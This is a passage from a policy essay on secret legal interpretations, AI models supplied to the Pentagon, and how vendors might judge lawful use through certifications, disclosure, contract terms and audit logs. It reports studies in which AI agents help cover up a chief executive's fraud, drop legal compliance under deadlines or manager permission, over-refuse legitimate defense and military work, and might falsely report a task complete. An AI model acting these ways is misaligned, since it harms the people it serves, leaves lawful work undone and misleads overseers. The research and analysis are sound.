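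Some published law also fits AI systems badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intent, a concept that does not transfer easily to AI, and that conduct that is harmless from a person may do harm at a machine's speed and scale. Both problems arise here. OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, but the model cannot observe the analyst's intention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic told the Pentagon in negotiations that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which the word "intentionally" might exclude from OpenAI's ban.

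### Agents designed to refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal for making models follow the law. It argues that developers should design AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence, to refuse illegal actions. Agents should refuse even when the order comes from their principal, the person or organization they work for. The proposal gives priority to core constitutional and criminal law and to agents that work for governments, and it does not insist on obedience to every law.

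Their argument starts from the reasons human officials have for obeying the law. Officials may fear prosecution, a lawsuit or disgrace, or may simply be unwilling to do wrong. An agent loyal only to its principal, which they call an "AI henchman", has none of these reasons. They imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by secretly stopping his prescribed medicine, causing the prisoner to go blind. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person and the state may be immune. They also note that a would-be dictator now needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them will refuse.

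The idea draws on the ordinary law of agency. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this law assumes human agents keep their own duty to obey the law and answer for their own violations. The changes to Stellar Wind in 2004 depended on officials who took that duty seriously enough to risk their jobs. Models doing those officials' work would not have provided the same check if they had accepted whatever the White House told them.

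The proposal is easy to apply when a request is clearly criminal. For disputed law, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent either rely on its own judgment of what the law means or predict how a court would rule. An agent relying on its own judgment might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find prediction more appealing because it ties the agent to a human institution with recognized authority. The agent would have to ignore improper influences on the outcome, such as its own ability to hide evidence or the chance of a presidential pardon. Federal judges already do something similar when they apply state law and have to predict what the state's highest court would decide.

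Under this method, the model would apply the court reading in the phone-location case. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. The model can still estimate what a court would hold if it heard both sides. It would have fewer comparable rulings to reason from, but prediction would not be hopeless. For example, a model could have compared the phone-records program with grand jury subpoenas years before the Second Circuit did.

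A harder question is whether Congress could require agents that would sometimes refuse to follow the interpretations that OLC issues on the president's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this question and leave it open. One answer is that a model that declines to help overrules nobody, just as an officer who resigns over an order leaves the government's legal position unchanged. But the comparison is weaker when a model refuses every analyst in every agency on the same ground, because that is closer to a veto than to a resignation. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a related concentration of power, in which one judge could change the law for all agents at once, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

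Unpublished law is a more basic problem for the proposal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue for aligning agents with law instead of moral values because legislatures enact laws democratically, the law comes from a small set of recognized sources, its prohibitions are fairly precise, and disputes about it can be settled in established ways. A classified interpretation has hardly any of these advantages. Voters never saw it, an agent cannot find it in the recognized sources, and the people affected can rarely bring a dispute about it to court.

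A designer could have the agent give no weight to legal interpretations it cannot read. This rule is defensible, and Fuller would probably have approved of it. A model following it in 2010 would have refused to work on the phone-records program that the FISC had approved.

O'Keefe and colleagues observed in 2025 that leading AI companies were already instructing their agents to follow the law. But that instruction alone does not specify whose reading of the law a model should follow, or how much weight it should give an official's assurance. Altman's statements about OpenAI's role don't settle this either, because they are inconsistent. Under one, OpenAI's models would have to accept the executive branch's reading, while under the other they would sometimes have to reject it.

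### How well models apply law they can read

Models do well on exam-style legal questions. According to the workshop's proceedings, o3, an OpenAI model, earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark on military rules, includes questions about when troops may engage a target and how they must treat detainees. Twenty models averaged between 81.1 and 95.4 percent correct.

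Models do much worse when they have to act and nobody mentions the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gave seven models 600 harmless-looking office requests in areas such as data protection, copyright and discrimination. A model could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, depending on how it used its software tools. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 percent of runs, and the worst in 38.1 percent. Gemini's results barely changed when the researchers added the text of the relevant European laws and an instruction to comply to its system prompt.

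These models date from 2025, and the researchers had to discard many runs in which a model never used the necessary tool, so the percentages are rough. The failure to improve is more interesting than the scores because it shows that a model can be given the rule and still not apply it while carrying out a task. If that holds for newer models, disclosing a classified opinion to a model would not guarantee that it followed the opinion.

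Some developers have produced models that refuse to help a boss commit an obvious crime. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times on a scenario in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence. Most models complied. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 did so every time, and Grok-4 did so half the time. But two Claude models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused consistently. The phone-location request contains no comparable sign of a crime, because its text mentions no victim and nothing to cover up.

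There is also evidence that models do not connect their legal reasoning to their decisions well. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time. In 57.5 percent of responses they engaged with the reason that undermined the rule, but they generally still declined to help. This matters for secret law because a model would have to judge, among other things, whether a classified directive is legitimate. It might reason well about that question and then do what it would have done anyway.

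### How claims of authority change the answer

An agency that wants fewer refusals might tell the model that the work has approval. In experiments, such statements have made models more likely to refuse in some cases and less likely in others.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made to language models during a US network-defense competition. The models refused 11.6 percent of the requests that did not mention authorization and 21.8 percent of those that did. Students might have mentioned authorization mainly when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers removed the claims and resubmitted the same tasks. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. Their explanation is that attackers often pretend to have permission, so models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. The three models they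 tested date from 2024.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found the same pattern in newer but much smaller models. They gave four open-weight models 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without a statement that the user was a defense lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. Three of the models refused significantly more often when the user claimed a legal role. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly refused anything either way. They also tested the models on 1,652 passages from real Swiss criminal judgments. When the user claimed to work for a supreme court, Llama 3.1 refused to process 69 percent of the English versions, up from 18.8 percent. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none.

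*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models acted as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, and suppliers with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated the rule as a firm requirement and added no other pressure, most models obeyed it every time. The researchers then switched to a neutral statement that the regulation existed and added a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier. They tested each model with four descriptions of the penalty, and compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty.

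The softer wording makes that result less damning, because a model could have taken the regulation as background. But urgency reduced compliance even more than permission did. With a weak penalty and the neutral wording, compliance fell to 9 percent or less for every model when the user mentioned a deadline. A standing instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored only one of the twelve models, Qwen 3.5 Flash, to full compliance. Military users routinely face deadlines. The study did not include Claude or OpenAI's closed models, so it does not show how the models on the Pentagon's classified networks would behave.

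These results probably differ because the models could not check the claims made to them and reacted to how the requests sounded. The students and lawyers asked about subjects that sound dangerous, and a claim of authority made the models more suspicious. The purchasing assistants were ordering printer toner, which sounds harmless, and a manager's permission gave them a reason to do the convenient thing.

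If so, the model is likely to comply with the phone-location request, because it looks like data analysis. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) warns that people can phrase surveillance requests in neutral technical terms, as data analysis or software design, which may not trigger safeguards trained on openly harmful language. A model may be more likely to refuse a soldier who asks how a bomb works than an analyst who asks where ten thousand people sleep.

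### What a certification is worth to the model

A certification is better evidence than an analyst's claim, at least if the model can confirm that a responsible official signed it. How much better depends on how often officials also certify unlawful requests, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The figures that follow are illustrative and are not estimates of any agency's behavior.

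Suppose an agency makes 10,000 requests and 9,500 of them, or 95 percent, are lawful on the court reading. Officials certify 99 percent of the lawful requests, which is 9,405. If they also certify 90 percent of the 500 unlawful ones, they add another 450. The probability that a certified request is lawful is then:

9,405 / (9,405 + 450) = 95.4 percent

The model already had reason to believe that 95 percent of requests were lawful, so it has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that officials certify only 10 percent of the unlawful requests, or 50. The probability becomes:

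9,405 / (9,405 + 50) = 99.5 percent

Officials approve lawful requests equally often in both examples. In the second, they usually reject unlawful requests, so their certification is stronger evidence that a request is lawful.

A model can learn more from a missing certification than from a certification. In the first example, officials leave 95 lawful and 50 unlawful requests uncertified, so an uncertified request has a 66 percent chance of being lawful. In the second, they leave 95 lawful and 450 unlawful requests uncertified, and the chance drops to 17 percent. The attorney general's missing signature in March 2004 was this kind of evidence.

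Which example is more realistic depends on why a request is unlawful. If an analyst wants to track a former spouse, an official reviewing the request will probably refuse to sign, and the signing rate may be 10 percent or lower. If the whole program rests on a mistaken classified opinion, the official will sign because the program is lawful under that opinion, and the rate will be close to 100 percent. Certification can therefore protect well against a rogue analyst, but it offers hardly any protection when the executive branch relies on an interpretation of the law that a court would reject.

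The starting figure of 95 percent is an average over all of an agency's requests to a model, most of which are routine. A court might go either way on the phone-location request, so 50 percent is a fairer starting point for it. A certification raises that to only 52 percent if it comes from officials who certify 90 percent of unlawful requests, and to 91 percent if it comes from the stricter officials.

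A model should not treat repeated certifications as further evidence that requests are lawful when the certifications all depend on the same legal opinion. If an agency sends a thousand certified requests under one opinion, and the opinion is wrong, the model will help with a thousand unlawful searches.

### Four policies for a model in doubt

A developer could train a model to trust certifications, to apply only published law, to refuse when unsure, or to pass doubtful requests to a person. The same illustrative numbers allow a rough comparison of these options. Assume the less reliable officials, who certify 90 percent of unlawful requests. Assume also that the model's reading of published law matches the court reading 90 percent of the time, for lawful and unlawful requests alike, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the officials'. The model counts as unsure if it lacks a certification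 or reads published law as forbidding the request.

| Policy | Unlawful requests the model helps with, out of 500 | Lawful requests it refuses, out of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the certification | 450 | 95 |
| Apply published law only | 50 | 950 |
| Refuse when unsure | 45 | About 1,036 |
| Escalate when unsure | 45, plus any that the reviewer approves | Only those the reviewer rejects, but about 1,036 wait for an answer |

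A model that trusts the certification checks only that the paperwork exists and covers the task. This lets work continue and puts responsibility on an official who can read the law. But the model will then take part in whatever the executive branch has persuaded itself is lawful, the same weakness as in the phone companies' arrangement after 2001.

A model that applies published law with 90 percent accuracy would refuse 450 of the 500 unlawful requests, but it would also refuse 950 of the 9,500 lawful ones, so about two refusals in three would be mistakes. Lawful requests are so much more common that even a 10 percent error rate among them produces more wrongful refusals than there are unlawful requests. Given the European results, 90 percent may also be too optimistic. A large share of the mistakes would involve programs with classified interpretations, where the published text is most likely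 to mislead.

Refusing when unsure adds little protection and blocks still more lawful work. It would make sense only for uses where a single wrong answer is catastrophic. In the first Bayes example, there are about 21 lawful certified requests for every unlawful one, so refusing them all is worthwhile only if helping with an unlawful request does more than 21 times as much harm as refusing a lawful one. With the stricter officials, the harm would have to be 188 times as great. Someone could reasonably judge that matching a whole city's phones to names meets the first threshold but translating a document does not.

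Escalating a request to a human reviewer helps to the extent that the reviewer can reach a different answer from the officials who sign certifications. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to consult human lawyers in hard cases, and in this example the model would send about 15 percent of requests to a reviewer. If the reviewer works for the agency and follows the same classified opinion as the officials, the reviewer will approve every certified request that the model questioned, including 405 unlawful ones, and turn down the uncertified ones. The totals are then the same as if the model had trusted the certification from the start, but the process is slower.

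For most requests, trusting a verified certification seems the most sensible of the four options, because the request is ordinary and the main danger is an individual who abuses the system. But the model should escalate the phone-location request, because the published law is unsettled, the search affects a great many people, and nobody can take back the names once the analyst has them. It should tell the reviewer which facts and which legal question caused the doubt. That would at least create a record that somebody had raised the issue.

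### The cost of refusing lawful work

The people affected by an unlawful search may never find out about it. Wrongful refusals are easier to see, and they can be serious. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help hardening a system against attack, one of the most urgent jobs the student defenders had. A person who is refused can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but an automated defender might fail at that step and report the task complete, leaving the network vulnerable. In the phone-location case, the analyst may really be looking for a foreign courier, and a refusal could let the courier get away.

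How often models refuse military work depends greatly on the questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 publicly available models on 221 queries that US Army veterans wrote as realistic examples of what soldiers might ask. The models refused between 25.8 and 98.2 percent of the queries, with GPT-5.2 refusing 95.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 45.1 percent. These rates overstate the everyday problem, since the veterans chose queries that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. On *ARMOR 2025*, the model that refused most often refused only 1.7 percent of questions, though refusals tended to fall on high-stakes subjects such as detainees and the use of force.

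The Pentagon had a real problem to solve when it asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", but what it obtained is in dispute. The phrase comes from a contract document labeled P00003, which expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. According to Biddle, the document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as national security models with minimal refusal rates. A separate paper signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

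OpenAI says this text was only a draft, and a Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". But the reporter had asked only for final contracts, and the government had not marked any of the released documents as a draft. Days after retracting the confirmation, the government's lawyer said this was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out everything under it.

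Two direct denials make it fairly likely that the phrase "minimal refusal" is not in force. OpenAI may have agreed to a different target for refusals in the redacted section, or to none. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also have a milder meaning, because a model that refused only unlawful requests would rarely refuse if nearly all requests were lawful. In the illustrative example, a perfect model would refuse 5 percent of requests. But a developer who is paid to lower total refusals has no reason to stop at 5 percent.

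Even the total number of refusals can mislead, because a simple count could include responses that use the language of refusal but give the analyst substantial help anyway. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* calls for audits of such responses.

It would be better to measure wrong refusals and wrong help separately, which requires sample requests marked with the correct answers. Under published law, outside lawyers could mark them and argue about the difficult ones. Where a classified interpretation applies, only government lawyers could do this, and they would presumably follow the executive reading. A vendor that trained its model to score well on such a test would be teaching it the secret interpretation through examples, without anyone at the company having read the opinion or had a chance to object to it.

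## Disclosing the legal interpretation

If the government disclosed its secret interpretation, a vendor would not have to learn it from marked examples. The government could publish the whole opinion, release a redacted text or a summary, list the opinion in a public index, tell congressional committees, or let the vendor's cleared lawyers read it. Any of these would make the rule easier to know, but none would show what an analyst is doing with the model.

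Publishing the interpretation helps most, because people outside the contract can then test it. If the opinion on matching phones to names were public, a vendor's lawyers could compare it with *Carpenter*, scholars could criticize it, and opponents could look for someone able to sue. OLC's published opinion on presidential records received much of this scrutiny in April and May 2026. In a letter released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), senators told the head of OLC on May 4 that courts, not the executive branch, have the power to settle what the law is. The federal judge provisionally ruled against the opinion sixteen days later.

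Publishing a legal interpretation does not guarantee a strong reaction. *OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, notes that a much smaller change to that act under George W. Bush led to several hearings and a bipartisan bill. Its author saw nothing like that in 2026.

### The duty to publish surveillance court opinions

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 created the main American duty to publish secret law. Under the current text, in GovInfo's *Title 50*, the director of national intelligence must review each FISC opinion that contains "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law" and publish as much of it as practicable. The director may redact the opinion, or may waive publication to protect national security. If the director waives publication, the attorney general must write a public summary of the interpretation.

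Goitein pointed out in 2016 that this duty leaves the executive branch a lot of discretion. Nobody outside the branch checks which interpretations it considers significant, and the director could in theory black out every sentence but one. The duty also covers only surveillance court opinions, so it excludes OLC opinions, presidential directives and agency rules.

Disclosure worked in 2025. In August, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released two opinions from that year. In September, it released a redacted version of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion on Section 702 (ODNI, 2025).

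The March 2026 opinion, which found major compliance problems, is still secret. Wyden called up a bill on April 30 to force its release, according to the floor record on Congress.wiki (2026), and the Intelligence Committee's leaders promised him they would press for the opinion to be released. They asked for its release by May 15, but the administration refused, as Wyden (2026) told his colleagues in June. The opinion was 72 days overdue when EPIC sued on November 24 (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

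That count assumes that the government had 180 days from the date of the opinion. The statute, as Congress amended it in 2024, gives the director 180 days from the start of the review and sets no date for starting. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff have accused the administration of breaking the law, but the government may have a technical defense if it began the review late. It would still have to explain why it departed from its own public documentation, which describes a review "within 180 days of issuance", a period that ended on September 13, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026). Congress could close the gap by counting the 180 days from the day the court rules.

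The ACLU argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to read FISC opinions, with only the redactions that secrecy requires. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021, as the ACLU reported in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge*. The government had argued that the justices lacked the power to review the lower courts' decisions, a claim the dissent called "extraordinary," as quoted by Americans for Prosperity.

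### Getting opinions out of OLC

OLC decides for itself which opinions to publish. In the fall of 2026, the Justice Department added opinions on magnet schools and food recalls, among others, to its *Office of Legal Counsel* page. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that in 1991 the office published 13 of an estimated 625 opinions it had given to other agencies.

Anyone who wants the rest can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but usually also has to sue. Perlin (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony on Fiscal Year 2027 Appropriations* that her watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, had made 17 requests for OLC documents since 2016 and received records in response to three.

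In 2016, Congress barred the government from using the deliberative-process privilege, which protects internal discussion before a decision, to withhold records that are at least 25 years old. Scholars sued for OLC's older opinions on that basis, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Secret Law* page describes hundreds of opinions, some from as early as the 1940s, that its litigation made public. But the 25-year limit does not apply to classified information, and 25 years is far too long for a vendor to wait. John Yoo's first memo on Stellar Wind reached that age in November 2026.

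Disclosure of newer opinions depends largely on whether an agency has adopted OLC's reasoning as its own policy. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold a memo on the FBI's surveillance powers, reasoning that the FBI had not adopted the memo. Privacy SOS criticized the decision in *Federal court rules in favor of secret law*. Later that year, the Second Circuit ordered the release of a redacted OLC opinion on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, with a drone, partly because officials had defended the same reasoning in public. The court later let the government withhold other opinions on targeted killing. Goitein notes that the court could not fully explain that decision without revealing protected material.

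Engelmayer's finding that the Pentagon had adopted the boat-strike opinion fits this pattern. The government's claim that OLC only gives advice has also become harder to defend. Perlin quotes a February 2025 presidential order as making the office's opinions "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". The plaintiffs won on that point but still do not have the opinion. A vendor that had to decide this month whether to allow a use could not wait for such a case to finish.

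Bills to force publication have made little progress. For the 2020 budget, the House wanted a list of all OLC opinions, but the final explanatory statement instead "strongly urged" the office to publish appropriate ones, according to First Branch Forecast's *Improving Congress and Public Access to OLC Opinions* (2020). A bill described in EPIC's *Senators Duckworth and Leahy Re-Introduce DOJ OLC Transparency Act* would have required the release of past and future opinions, but nobody appears to have revived it in the current Congress. A broader bill that Representative Raskin's office (2026) posted in March has a section on publishing OLC opinions, but only those on budget and appropriations law. The U.S. House (2026) version, H.R. 8831, keeps that section.

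The Duckworth and Leahy bill went furthest, but even it exempted classified material. The opinion on matching phones to names could have stayed secret under any of these proposals.

### What survives redaction

The released opinions mostly suggest that a legal opinion about a secret program can still be informative after officials have removed the secrets. Between 2013 and 2016, the government made public 88 FISC orders and opinions, compared with five in the previous 35 years. Outsiders have learned a good deal from such texts. In April 2026, for example, the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) used a redacted FISC opinion to document continuing violations by the FBI. The redacted al-Awlaki opinion let readers follow how OLC had concluded that a law against killing Americans abroad did not forbid a lawful military operation.

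Some disclosures reveal too little. Judges redacted many rulings on Guantánamo detainees so heavily that, in Goitein's view, only people with clearances fully understand the legal standard for holding someone there. The redacted rulings on which companies must assist with Section 702 are more of a problem for a vendor, because a company can follow the argument about what counts as a provider but still be unable to tell whether it applies to its own business.

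Redaction therefore seems to preserve legal reasoning better than the reader's ability to apply it. That might be enough for the phone-location request, because a redacted opinion could still explain why government lawyers think the statute allows agencies to match purchased records without a warrant, and the vendor would recognize the use. The vendor would learn much less from a redacted opinion on a secret technique.

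### When secrecy makes surveillance unlawful

European human rights law treats publishing the rules as part of what makes surveillance lawful. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", and the European Court of Human Rights has read those words to require rules that people can find and whose effects they can foresee. Foreseeability here means that people can learn, in general terms, what the authorities may do and what limits apply. As *Transparency and surveillance* (2016) explains, they need not be able to predict when the authorities will intercept their messages.

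Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, applied this test after Snowden's leaks. Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty and other groups complained that British agencies were receiving private communications that the NSA had collected under Section 702. The agencies had internal rules for requesting and handling this material, but the rules were not public, or were "below the waterline", as the government's lawyer put it.

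The tribunal's *Liberty/Privacy No 1* (2014) judgment explains how some of the rules became public. The tribunal first heard five days of public argument on assumed facts, so that the government did not have to confirm any operation. It then held a closed hearing without the complainants, examined the rules, and considered which parts the government could disclose. The government agreed to release a short summary.

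According to the summary, British agencies could ask a foreign government for unanalyzed intercepts if a British interception warrant already covered the communications and the agencies could not get them under it. Without a warrant, they could ask only if they were not deliberately evading British law, and a minister had to decide personally. The agencies had never made such a request. They also had to treat whatever they received as if they had intercepted it themselves.

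In December 2014 the tribunal found the arrangements lawful, with one hypothetical exception. Two months later, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2015) ruled that the same arrangements had violated the convention until the government disclosed the summary, "but now complies". The disclosure let the public read an outline of the agencies' rules for handling the material, but the rules had not become stricter. According to Bernal's *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first time in its fifteen years that the tribunal had upheld a complaint against the intelligence services.

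If a British vendor with a lawful-use clause had supplied a model that sorted those intercepts in 2013, it would have been assisting with an unlawful practice even if every analyst had followed every internal rule. But without seeing the rules, the vendor could have argued that the practice was unlawful by pointing out that nothing public described them. An American vendor cannot argue that secrecy alone makes an interpretation invalid.

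The British test, however, requires little disclosure. The tribunal required only that the government confirm that rules exist and "signpost" their content, and that someone oversee them. Simonsen (2015), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, was struck by how little the decisive paragraphs contained, given that they turned an unlawful system into a lawful one. Disclosure was also an easy choice for the government, because the summary revealed safeguards. It would probably have fought harder to hide a permission as surprising as the American reading of "relevant".

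Publishing a rule also does not make it a good one. In the same 2014 judgment, the tribunal upheld Britain's bulk interception system. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), mainly because the system lacked safeguards such as independent approval of warrants. The court did accept the rules on requests to foreign governments.

### An index and a time limit

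When an opinion has to stay secret, the government could still admit that it exists. Goitein proposes a public index of all secret law that gives at least the date and general subject of each item. Her sample entries for FISC opinions also show whether the government considers each opinion significant and whether anyone is reviewing it for release. People could then request a particular document, and a judge could examine the reasons for withholding it.

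An index would have prevented a misunderstanding in 2026. Some journalists assumed that the secret interpretation Wyden had warned about was in the FISC's March 17 opinion. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reported that it was in a different document. The March opinion dealt with "filtering tools" that analysts used to narrow Section 702 data without running a formal search for a person. A vendor that confused the two documents might have asked the Pentagon about filtering, received an honest answer, and believed that its question about the secret interpretation was settled.

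Dates would be useful as well. If OpenAI is right that its contract fixes the law at signing, an index would show which opinions came later. (A cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint published in advance, could prove an opinion's date without revealing its subject.)

In April, Perlin asked Congress for a more modest measure, a public list of the OLC opinions in effect. The list would cover any opinion "followed by government officials or contractors", which would seem to include one that an AI vendor had to accept under a lawful-use clause. But officials could still withhold a classified title, and an entry that read only "Section 702" would cast doubt on thousands of requests without showing which ones relied on the opinion.

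Goitein would also make an interpretation's secrecy expire after four years unless officials justified it again. Because officials tend to renew secrecy automatically, she would require unanimous approval from a panel drawn from several agencies and allow only two renewals, for a maximum of twelve years. She based the panel on an existing one that hears appeals over classified documents. People seeking release have historically succeeded there about 75 percent of the time, which suggests that agencies are willing to reject one another's unnecessary secrecy.

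Goitein's time limit would have done little about the phone records, but her restrictions on what may be secret would have mattered more. Under her schedule, the 2006 interpretation would have come up for review in 2010, and with two renewals it could have stayed secret until 2018, five years after Snowden leaked it. Her restrictions would forbid secrecy for pure legal analysis, and for any interpretation that public case law contradicts or does not support. The government could have kept the names of its targets secret, but it would have had to publish its reading of "relevant" before using it. It would probably have to publish the legal reasoning in the phone-location opinion too, since *Carpenter* did not deal with purchased records.

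### Telling Congress or the vendor's lawyers

The attorney general already has to give the intelligence and judiciary committees each significant FISC opinion within 45 days. A 2008 bill would have required OLC to report to Congress when the office concluded, for example, that a statute was unconstitutional. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never took it up.

Members of Congress who know of a secret interpretation can tell other members about it. Senator Wyden's office announced in April that he would leave a classified letter about the secret reading of Section 702 for House members to read in a secure office. In June, he left senators and their cleared staff another letter, which described the FISC's findings. These letters may improve how members vote, but a vendor gets only the public hint that something is wrong.

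A vendor's own cleared lawyer could read the opinion and apply it to the product, but courts probably wouldn't order the government to allow it. In *United States v. Daoud* (2014), the Seventh Circuit held that defense lawyers with security clearances had no right to see the surveillance materials in their client's criminal case, and a company with only a contract at stake has a weaker claim than a person facing prison. The vendor would therefore have to negotiate both access and permission for the lawyer to give uncleared executives some kind of answer. The Ninth Circuit has set a partial precedent for such an answer. It held that the Treasury, which had used classified evidence against an Islamic charity, should have supplied an unclassified version or found some other way to reduce the unfairness.

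### A contract term about undisclosed interpretations

A vendor could also ask the government to promise that it is not relying on secret law, or to admit that it is. None of the published 2026 terms does this. In plain words, the term could read:

> The government does not justify its use of this model with any legal interpretation that it has withheld from the public. If it needs to rely on one, it will first give the vendor written notice of the interpretation's date, the published law it concerns, and the kind of use it affects. Until the vendor has that notice, "lawful" means lawful under the published law, read without the interpretation.

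Under this term, the agency in the phone-location case would have to tell the vendor that an undisclosed interpretation of the communications privacy statute affects the analysis of purchased location data. The vendor would not learn the interpretation or the government lawyers' reasoning. But it would know that the published text might be misleading, and could ask to see the interpretation, exclude that use or accept the risk. It could also instruct the model to send requests for this analysis to a reviewer instead of relying on the model's own reading of the statute.

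The notice would sometimes reveal the secret. In 2006 an accurate notice would have mentioned Section 215 and bulk phone records, which was most of what the government wanted to hide. The government could classify the notice, but then only the vendor's cleared staff could read it. Officials might also protect themselves by attaching a vague notice to every contract, which would be as uninformative as a certification they sign for every request.

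The contracting officer who signs for the agency may also not know the answer. That official would probably not have access to the boat-strike opinion, and in 2002 even the NSA's lawyers could not read the memos on Stellar Wind. A promise limited to what the contracting officer knows would therefore be nearly useless. The agency's general counsel would have to ask OLC and answer on behalf of the whole executive branch, and OLC would need a complete internal list of its opinions, including advice it gave orally.

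The parties would also argue about what counts as an interpretation. An agency could say that it was merely applying the statute, just as the executive branch can decide that a FISC opinion is not "significant". To reduce these disputes, the term could use Goitein's test and require notice whenever the agency's position contradicts public case law or has no support in it.

The promise would be hard to enforce in court. A vendor would usually learn of a breach only through a leak or a later release, and would then have to show that it had lost money. The government could invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did against the Navy's contractors in *General Dynamics*. It could also argue that the official who signed lacked the authority to make the promise, since federal contracts generally bind the government only when the signer has that authority.

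The last sentence of the term avoids some of these problems because it changes what the contract permits. Without notice, a secret interpretation cannot make a use lawful for the purposes of the contract, much as a phone company does not have to accept an unsigned certification. The scholar Dakota Rudesill has proposed a similar principle for the whole legal system, under which public law would prevail whenever secret law conflicts with it. A vendor does not need to read anything classified to know that it has received no notice. But it would still have to know that an analyst was matching phones to names, and Anthropic could not see that on Claude Gov.

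## Auditing the use

An audit can show whether an analyst has used the model to match phones to names only if someone records what analysts do with it and someone else checks the records. The best public example is the FBI's searches of Section 702 data, because Congress required detailed records of them and several government bodies have published error rates.

### What to log

Before searching Section 702 data for an American's communications, an FBI employee must write down the specific facts that make the search likely to return foreign intelligence. The FBI keeps that statement with the search term, the date and the employee's identity. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how this requirement developed. In 2019 employees could pick a ready-made justification from a list. From 2021 they had to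 write their own before opening the results, but some found ways to read the results without writing anything. Since September 2023 they have had to enter the text before the search will run. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to less than 1 percent in the year after April 2024. Other reforms took effect in the same years, so the written justifications account for only part of the drop.

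A log for the phone-location case would need to record more than the FBI's four items, because whether the use was lawful depends on where the data came from and what the model did with it.

| What the log should hold | Who or what supplies it | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| The user's identity and role | The agency's login system | The list of people authorized to do the work |
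| The full request, with any files and system prompt | The software that runs the model | The stated purpose |
| The model's answer and any tools it used | The software that runs the model | What the approval covered |
| The origin of the data | A label attached when the agency acquired it | The purchase contract or court order |
| The purpose and the facts behind it | The analyst, before the request runs | The case file |
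| The approval | The approving official's digital signature | The rules on who may approve, and for how long |
| The legal basis, with a number for any classified opinion | The agency's lawyers | The opinion, if the auditor may read it |

Software should fill in as much of the audit record as possible. FBI employees, for example, label their own searches as concerning Americans or foreigners, and one mislabeled a search for an American to avoid writing a justification.

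The opinion's number is useful even to an auditor who cannot read the opinion. If OLC withdraws the opinion or a court rejects it, the agency can search the log for the number and find every use that relied on it. Without the number, somebody would have to reread the whole log and guess which uses were affected.

### Who reads it

An agency that keeps the only copy of a log can alter it. Giving the vendor a readable copy would solve that problem but would also give a company the names of intelligence targets. The Pentagon does not even send Anthropic the risk scores from Claude Gov. An inspector general or a court could hold the second copy instead.

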